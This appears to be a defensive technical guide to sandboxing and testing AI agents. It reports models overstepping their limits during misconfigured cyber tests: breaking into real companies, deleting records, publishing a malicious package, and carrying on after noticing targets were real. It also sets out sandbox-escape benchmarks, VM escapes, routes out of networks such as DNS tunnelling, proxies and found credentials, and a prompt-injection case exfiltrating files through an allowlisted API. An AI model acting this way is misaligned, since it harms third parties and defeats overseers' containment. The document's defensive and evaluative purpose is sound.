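Claude Cowork also runs on the user's computer, but it is meant for office workers, many of whom can't tell a safe shell command from a harmful one. Anthropic therefore isolates its code in a full virtual machine, built with Apple's or Microsoft's virtualisation software, so that containment doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Code inside can access only the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. Login credentials stay outside, and Cowork can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions. The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

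In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its commands. No outside process could grant the agent an exception, which was an advantage over Claude Code. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. However, the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in it could expose the user's computer directly.

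Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to other tools and data, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break after updates, and some needed to reach databases on the host. This seems a bigger concession than moving the loop. NVIDIA warns that such programs can let an attacker bypass the sandbox, and recommends isolating them along with everything else the agent starts. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which to allow.

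### Two recurring errors

Several of the failures Anthropic reports had little to do with the sandbox's strength. One recurring error was processing untrusted files too early. When a developer opens a downloaded project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let Claude Code act on the folder's contents before the user had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a settings file while starting up. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws, since patched, in the US government's vulnerability database. One let a project's code run early, and the other could leak the user's access keys.

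Anthropic solved this by ignoring a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder. It advises other developers to be as suspicious of local files as they are of requests from the internet. An agent that can edit its own settings is also a danger, because a command planted in one session may run outside the sandbox in the next. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking such edits even when the user approves them.

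The other error is to rely on home-made components that are weaker than the mature ones around them. In Anthropic's products, gVisor, the system-call filters and the hypervisors all worked as intended, but a proxy that Anthropic had written to control outgoing connections let a user's files leave through an approved address. Attackers and researchers have searched the mature components for flaws for years. Far fewer people have examined one company's proxy, so review time is best spent on the newest code.

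The Trail of Bits result limits this advice, because GPT-5.6-Cyber found flaws in QEMU, a mature component, that human attackers had missed or not reported. Mature software is still the better choice, provided that someone updates it promptly and puts a second barrier behind it. Even a sound sandbox doesn't protect everything it can reach. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that an attacker doesn't need to break out if the sandbox can already connect to a vulnerable service on the host.

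### Matching the method to the use

Engineers disagree about which agents need a virtual machine. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, reported on a panel in April 2026 where Google's Janet Kuo said that an ordinary container may be fine for an agent that only summarises text, but that one that runs generated code or shell commands needs stricter isolation. NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser wanted a sandbox for any software that its operator does not fully trust, because prompt injection could make even a summariser do something else. The panel as a whole favoured virtual machines, which is unsurprising because it included the founder of Kata Containers, a project that runs each container inside a small virtual machine. Kuo's distinction is more practical, as long as the summariser has no tools.

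With coding assistants, the bigger problem may be getting people to use a sandbox at all. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents for *SideKernel* and found that only 26 currently used one. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's professional and university contacts. About a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

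An offensive-cyber test puts a skilled attacker inside the sandbox, which justifies far more inconvenience, and the tester can usually wait a few seconds for a machine to start. But OpenAI said in August 2026 that higher security standards for its training and test environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A reasonable design runs the agent in a microVM on a dedicated machine that holds nothing worth stealing, in case the agent defeats the hypervisor. The tester also has to close the network, or the agent can escape through it.

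| Use | Suggested method | Why it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tool that runs code | A gVisor container or microVM on the provider's servers, deleted after each session | Keeps customers apart and never touches the user's computer | No lasting workspace; some software may not run |
| Coding assistant | A permission sandbox for the developer's own projects; a microVM for unfamiliar code or unattended work | Fast enough for constant use, with a stronger boundary when the risk is higher | The permission sandbox leaves the host's kernel exposed; the microVM takes more setting up |
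| Offensive-cyber test | A microVM on dedicated machines, with full virtual machines for targets that need Windows | The agent may be able to break a hypervisor, so nothing valuable should share its hardware | Extra machines, frequent updates and a thorough wipe between tests |

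## Closing the network and checking that it is closed

A sandbox can fully confine an agent's code and still leave the agent connected to the internet. Egress control limits where the agent can connect. The usual starting point is default denial, which blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. The alternative, a list of forbidden sites, would have to name every site that an agent could misuse.

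Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default. In it, the company also asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to normally allow their sandboxes only one outside connection. That connection is to the API through which the harness sends text to the model and receives its replies.

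### Proxies, mirrors and caches

The bug-fixing agent needs a little more than that, because its installer downloads packages. The tester can give the sandbox a single exit through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. To download a library, the installer sends the proxy the name of the package server. The proxy makes the connection if the name is on the allowlist, refuses it otherwise, and records the request in both cases. It is best to run the proxy outside the sandbox, so that an agent that has taken over the sandbox can't edit the allowlist.

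Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can identify the site the agent is contacting but cannot read the request. An intercepting proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again, so it can allow downloads and refuse uploads. However, it takes more work to set up, and every secret in the traffic passes through it unencrypted.

Name lookups need a rule too. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's numeric address through a DNS server, and an agent can hide data in the name it looks up. If the sandbox's DNS server forwards unknown names to the internet, that data can get out even though the firewall blocks everything else.

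With a package mirror, staff copy packages onto a local server before the test, so the server needs no internet connection while the agent is running. A package cache downloads each package when the installer first requests it and keeps a copy. The cache is more convenient because nobody has to predict what the agent will need, but it requires the agent to be able to communicate with a machine that has internet access.

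### Indirect routes and stray credentials

An agent with no direct route to the internet can still get there through a machine that has one. OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and then Hugging Face, by exploiting a flaw in a package cache that their sandbox could contact. A web-search tool, a practice target or an approved site that fetches pages on request may also provide a route. To find such routes, a tester can list every service that the sandbox can reach, then everything that those services can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, only the software on the machines in between prevents the agent from reaching it.

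Credentials open further routes, because a service that refuses anonymous requests may accept one with a valid key. Keys are safest outside the sandbox, where a proxy can add them to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent then can't copy a key, but it can still misuse the service while the proxy is running, so each key should carry few rights.

Some sandboxes need their own credentials. Claude Cowork gives each virtual machine a single-session token with reduced rights, and the token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

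A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending the credential out. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud-service keys in 24 of 25 tries. Egress controls that blocked the outgoing request would have prevented this, as would file restrictions that kept the keys out of the agent's reach. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. When staff later shared the prompt that had worked on the company's internal chat, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The staff then added a marker string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

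Another option is to have a person approve connections. Cybersecurity Dive reports that government guidance on agents lists network egress among the actions that call for human approval because errors have serious consequences. Since users approve nearly everything, approval probably works better for an occasional new destination than for a stream of routine connections.

### What an allowlist lets through

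An allowlist approves whole sites, and each site may offer many functions. Anthropic learned this from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The sandbox worked perfectly, but the files still reached the attacker's Anthropic account because the proxy checked the destination and found it on the list.

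Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain approves everything anyone can do through it. The company added an intercepting proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which could have become another indirect route.

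The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement gives reasonable protection against an assistant that an attacker has deceived, but a tester who expects the agent to attack the sandbox itself should put the equivalent check outside it.

A milder failure occurred when Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the defensive security skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Callahan, Kimi K3 examined its network settings, confirmed that it could look up GitHub's address, downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* adds that Frontier Security had not meant to enable internet access and the model compromised no outside target.

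Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, and AISI blamed the tester's configuration. AISI has the better case on containment, because the model downloaded files over a working connection and did not break through anything, although Callahan calls the episode an escape. Frontier Security's own remedy, according to The Next Web (2026), is to block the network by default, allow as few connections as possible and check what the model did as well as its score. Even deliberately allowing GitHub, which many coding tasks need, would have given the model access to the answers along with the tools. A local copy of the necessary projects would have provided the tools without the answers.

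### What happened in Irregular's tests

An open network at the testing firm Irregular led to break-ins by models from four developers. Anthropic was the first to disclose them. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began to review its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

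All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular had built. The prompts described each environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The environments did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

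In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. It found the real company on the internet, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package mentioned earlier under a name it had found in a fictional company's setup instructions. It had reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, using credentials it found in the exercise. It then spent most of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI required an email address, and email providers required a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for one, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.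 The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a live database.

The last of the six runs involved an unreleased research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for the missing machine on the internet, which it could reach by sending its traffic through the practice targets. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into another company's systems.

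In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident and a seventh run. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of them. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

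### How the three Claude models reacted

Anthropic thought its first comparison of the three models it had reported on was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the comparison was not controlled. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model, the newest, stopped once it realised that its target was real.

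The September assessment largely refuted this interpretation. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, often after editing the evidence, and counted how often each model continued.

| Model | During the incident | In the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | Attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it |
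| Mythos 5 | Called the internet a simulation and continued | Took notice of evidence that the internet was real, but continued unless the evidence was unambiguous |
| Research model | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a company's name | Backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point |

The research model's restraint may therefore have been luck. Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model its tool outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Researchers also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target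 might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that in July it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. AI graders scored most of the replays, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

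Some of the results are useful for writing test prompts. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect hours later. However, the replays began close to harmful actions, when the model may have been unusually hard to stop. When the research model's instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

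Newer models are less willing to take harmful actions, but not by enough to make an open network safe. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and published its account on 4 August. OpenAI's model had broken into the real website mentioned earlier, and had also found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

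Meta confirmed a day later that its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. In a statement to CNN, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

On 18 September, Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google had known since the end of July but had judged that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials from a public repository. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it retrieved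 no information. Stopping in all three cases is a better record than Claude's, but Anthropic's replays are a reason not to assume that Gemini would always stop.

### Irregular's explanation and the word "escape"

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on the clash between an invented company name and a real domain. The evaluation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and checked it against real companies and websites, but missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model internal addresses for its target, and in the vast majority of runs it kept to those addresses. In a handful, it targeted the real domain, usually hundreds of turns into the run. These cases were hard to spot because the logs were full of attacks that were part of the test.

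Irregular puts the incident rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

The firm says that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which began with a single evaluation scenario. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the affair is mainly about managing a supplier, not about four laboratories each losing control of a model. The single-scenario explanation doesn't fit every detail, because Anthropic's July incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. The incidents clearly share unintended internet access, which allowed a careless name in one test and a vanished target in another to lead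 to attacks on real companies.

Irregular also sees nothing notable in the models' behaviour, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some of them carried on after recognising that the company was real.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s headline called Google's case a "breakout", but Irregular's account gives little support for that word or for "escape". A spokesperson described the earlier cases to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that Irregular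 corrected the problem the same day. However, Anthropic's earliest known incident had happened about six months before the discovery.

If an escape means breaking through a working barrier, Irregular is right. OpenAI likewise says that its case involved no sophisticated sandbox escape, and Anthropic says that Claude used an open path. But "open" can wrongly suggest that the agent's own machine was simply online. Mythos 5 got out using credentials it had found, and the research model got out through its targets. A tester who only tried to load a website from the agent's machine might have concluded that both environments were closed.

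### A pre-run checklist

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that checking every internet path beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Careful checks take time, but an incident can also delay testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests in August and announced only on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access.

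The following checks would have caught most of the faults described above.

1. Probe every outbound path from inside. Start on the agent's machine, then repeat from each practice target. Try to contact a server that you control on the internet, using its name, its numeric address, the proxy, the package service and each of the agent's tools. Read that server's log as well as the error messages in the sandbox. Also try a connection that ought to work, so that a faulty probe doesn't pass for a closed network.
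2. Search the sandbox and the targets for credentials. Remove any that work on a real service, and keep the key for the model's API outside.
3. Check every invented name on the day of the run, including companies, domains, email addresses and software packages. Somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last test.
4. Make the prompt match the facts. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The instruction still holds if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the claim becomes false.
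5. Confirm that the task has a permitted solution and that the targets will stay up for the whole run. Give the agent a way to end a broken task without penalty.
6. Agree the setup in writing with the vendor. Record which connections are open, which safeguards are off, what the prompt tells the agent, who controls the firewall and who carried out the probe.
7. Repeat the checks after every change to a target, tool, allowlist or package service, and when a new model arrives. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation, which is much easier if a script does the probing.

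A script tests only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to let the model under test look for weaknesses before the evaluation begins. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with no internet connection and under close human supervision.

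## Measuring whether an agent can break out

Anthropic asks its partners to have a model try to escape its own sandbox before an evaluation, which tests one model against one sandbox. Researchers also build benchmarks that put many models in the same deliberately weakened sandboxes and count how often each escapes. These benchmarks show how good models are at escaping and how fast they are improving, but they can't show that a particular sandbox will hold.

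### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026 the University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 exercises in escaping from a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as a sandbox within a sandbox. The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, and must read a file stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that reads the file has escaped from the container but is still confined to the virtual machine.

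The prompt tells the agent that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness to look for. The agent has a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and an internet connection but no search tool. Nobody is watching for intruders, so the agent doesn't need to be stealthy. Attacks on the hypervisor and attempts to manipulate staff are out of scope.

An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 based on how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. The first models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Each had five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt.

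| Level | Scenarios | Type of weakness | Time for a professional | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious configuration mistakes | Under 10 minutes | Nearly every attempt |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known mistakes that take a little searching to find | 10–30 minutes | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive privileges, or published flaws in the kernel or container software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
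| 4 | 2 | Published flaws that need research or several stages | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | Published flaws that need deep knowledge of the system | 1–2 hours | 0% |

The entries for levels 1 and 2 are inferred from the overall rates, which were about 50% for both models. Smaller models scored much lower, at 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The easy scenarios matter most in practice because they reproduce mistakes developers make when they set up tools and prototypes in a hurry.

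Many attempts cost about $1 each. If a model escapes in 40% of its attempts at a scenario, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one escape, for about $5. Each doubling of the token budget also raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A tester who sets a small token budget may therefore miss an escape that the agent would manage with a larger one.

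Marchand and colleagues also told two models which weakness was present. On hard scenarios, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate, while GPT-5 did about as well without the hint when given enough tokens. Keeping a sandbox's details secret may slow some agents down, but it is a weak defence.

The updated paper adds results for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario, including the five that no earlier model had solved. The paper compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which exaggerates the improvement. The 56% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so it succeeded in about 84% of attempts if it made the full 90. This is still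 a large gain over Opus 4.5, which was released less than five months earlier.

In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to break out. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure, on the grounds that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. Testers measuring how strong the boundary is should treat a crash as a near miss, because the agent found something it could damage.

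### Inner and outer protections

During development, models found ways out that the researchers had not planned. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an early summary of the work, mentions one, and the updated paper reports four. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine, which was meant to be the strong outer layer. In the other two, the agent used a different kernel flaw from the one the scenario was meant to test. The researchers closed these routes and now read the transcripts of successful runs to look for new ones, because the flag looks the same whichever way the agent obtains it.

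Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. An agent whose only goal is to obtain the flag has no reason to prefer the intended route to an easier one. For example, if the target is a carefully reviewed cryptographic library and the test runs in a container on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out and reading the answers may be easier than finding a subtle flaw in the library. An agent that did this would have escaped the container, and its score would misrepresent its ability to find flaws in the library.

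The paper distinguishes two kinds of protection. Inner protections are limits on the agent's behaviour that come from its training, such as a reluctance to attack things it was not asked to attack. Outer protections are built into the environment, and include hardware-enforced isolation, storing the answers where the agent has no permission to read them, and checking separately that the agent did the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. They consider this a mistake in security tests, which are meant to measure how well an agent finds unexpected ways in.

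A benchmark score can reflect both an agent's ability to escape and its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts at SandboxEscapeBench, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 scenarios at first, and in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before its tokens ran out. Some of the containers may have held only because the model was unwilling to continue. A tester who later switches to a helpful-only version would lose that protection.

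Outer protections also need testing, and capable models can help. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend canaries, random values hidden where an honest agent would never look. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has been somewhere it should not have been, and its score is invalid. Canaries don't prevent a breach, and they won't reveal one if the agent reads a canary but never repeats it.

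### Testing a virtual machine

Testers can safely test a container inside a virtual machine, but testing the virtual machine itself requires a stronger outer layer, such as a separate computer with nothing else on it. In a less cautious test in August 2026, a Trail of Bits developer used his own Linux development machine, which he said held nothing particularly important.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a specialist model, trained partly to find previously unknown flaws and judge how serious they are. The developer told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag exercise and had to break out of a virtual machine to read a file on the host, and he strengthened the setup each time it succeeded.

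| Boundary | Weaknesses the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's usual virtual machine, built with QEMU and KVM on Debian Linux | A flaw in the host's kernel, made public a few weeks earlier | The host froze after about an hour |
| The same, with Debian's latest updates | Publicly known bugs in a networking library that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape |
| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source code, with few features | Three previously unknown flaws, and one that Debian's kernel still contained | Escape, in a run of about 12 hours |
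| A Firecracker microVM | Kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed | The host froze, but the agent did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but in the first, the agent's attack crashed the host without reading the file, so SandboxEscapeBench would have scored it as a failure. The developer was sure the agent would have succeeded with a little more work, and the next two rounds support this view.

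Several features of the setup helped the agent. The harness ran on the host, outside the virtual machine, because the developer expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine. The agent could therefore have cheated, and the developer relied on inspecting the finished attack to rule that out. The host's protections against processor flaws were off, although the agent could not exploit this reliably. The agent could also download code and research papers. A laboratory that closed the network and ran the harness on another machine would have been harder to beat, but this test does not show by how much.

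Some ordinary precautions did work. Access rules on the host blocked one line of attack, and another flaw could not be exploited because the virtual machine had no display. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a QEMU maintainer, Paolo Bonzini, as saying that one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and 2003. That feature was still present even in the developer's stripped-down version. Removing unused features is therefore worthwhile, but finding them all is difficult.

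The Firecracker result is encouraging and fits Firecracker's stripped-down design, but it comes from a single trial, and the developer thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. The freeze also shows that code inside a microVM can still trigger flaws in the host's kernel. Trail of Bits recommends a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly, a limit on how long the agent runs, and a fresh environment for each use.

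### How quickly results go out of date

AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can break into a network, not whether it can get out of a sandbox. They are useful here because AISI keeps building harder ones, and the dates when models complete them show how long a defence lasts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built several harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy, where the builders planted no way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review.

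AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the Zero Energy range without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

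The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. Because of the error, we can't tell from the result whether the agents would have got in from the planned starting point. The error is less likely to explain the gap between the models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. Anyone who had tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was still using in July, would have concluded that the network was secure.

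Smaller tests had shown little sign of such a gap. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. In finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. When both models score close to the maximum, a test can't show how far apart they are on a harder task. At avoiding detection, they scored only 52% and 51%, so active defenders might have made a real difference in Zero Energy.

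Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra had not managed to attack "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, the same model was succeeding against a network that AISI had designed to be secure. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". But a buyer can't infer from a model's failure against one tester's targets that it is unable to attack well-defended systems in general.

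The cost figures also show why the test environment must be harder to escape than the target is to beat. An agent should not be able to escape a container for about $1 when the range inside it costs $168 to beat.

### What a pass and a fail show

A sandbox fails a test when the agent gets out. One confirmed escape proves that that model can break the boundary with that budget and configuration. It does not measure how often the model would try to escape without being told to, because the testers instruct it to escape.

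Testers also define escape differently. SandboxEscapeBench requires the agent to read a file outside the container. The escape tests in Inspect Evals' SandboxBench, a separate set of 15 public challenges, require it to write one there. An agent that could read everything on the host but change nothing would pass SandboxEscapeBench but fail SandboxBench's escape tests. Reading is the better criterion if the host holds secrets.

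A pass is much weaker evidence, partly for statistical reasons. An agent that escapes in 45% of independent runs has about a 5% chance of failing to escape in five runs. Ruling out an escape rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes about 30 runs without an escape, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

The agent may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the boundary. According to SandboxBench's documentation, "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked an attack or that the agent never properly attempted one. In one of the benchmark's escape challenges, three models failed because the container lacked files needed to build the attack. An attacker who brought those files might have succeeded.

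A useful precaution is to run the test twice, first on a copy of the sandbox with a known weakness planted in it and then on the real one. If the agent doesn't find the planted weakness, it is unwilling, too weak or badly equipped, and its failure to escape the real sandbox would be weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. As a related check, SandboxEscapeBench gives the model a working solution to confirm that each scenario is solvable and the scoring works.

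A benchmark of known flaws does not test whether an agent can escape through flaws that nobody has found yet. Every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench has a documented solution, and AISI notes that every escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public. Marchand and colleagues limited the benchmark to a fixed set of flaws so that they could compare models fairly. But a fully patched, correctly configured container would have none of the 18 weaknesses, and its owner could not use the scores to judge whether an agent could escape through a different one. In the last successful round against the virtual machine, GPT-5.6-Cyber relied on three flaws that were not on any list.

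Benchmarks built on known flaws also become less reliable over time. The numbered flaws in SandboxEscapeBench date from 2016 to 2024, so models have probably seen descriptions of them in training, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios, which reduces this problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose going further by replacing tasks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index, while keeping a few constant for comparison over time.

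To look for unknown flaws, the tester has to let the agent attack the real configuration, with no planted flaws. SandboxBench includes one such challenge, a default container, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it. That model is old by now, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, for example $10,000, and treating the environment as secure in practice if an agent told to break it can't do so for that amount. The budget should exceed what the agent will spend in the real evaluation. Testers should also report the date and the name of the model, because a stronger model may do the same work for far less.

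## Red-teaming the AI system and reading the results

A red-team exercise attacks the AI product itself: the model, the harness, the tools and the data within reach. The usual order is to map the product, choose the attacks, run them automatically and then by hand, grade the results, fix what failed and test again.

### Mapping the product and choosing attacks

The map lists every source of text that can reach the model, every tool the model can call and all the data it can read. The bug-fixing agent reads the developer's request, the project's files, package documentation and error messages. Testers look for paths from an input that an outsider controls to a tool that can do damage.

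Some inputs are easy to overlook. Anthropic points out that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description containing malicious instructions into the model's context. An agent also reloads any malicious instructions in its saved memory each time it starts. In a system of several agents, one agent may read a hostile web page and pass a summary to another, which trusts the summary more than it would the page itself.

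The testers then choose classes of attack and decide in advance what will count as success.

| Class | Example with the bug-fixing agent | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user asks for password-stealing code and calls it a school exercise | The agent writes code that works |
| Direct prompt injection | A colleague supplies a prompt with a harmful step hidden in it, and the developer pastes it in | A planted password leaves the sandbox |
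| Indirect prompt injection | A package's documentation tells the agent to switch off the login check | The saved code no longer checks logins |
| Data leakage | A user asks for sample data, and the agent can read real customer records | The reply contains a planted record |
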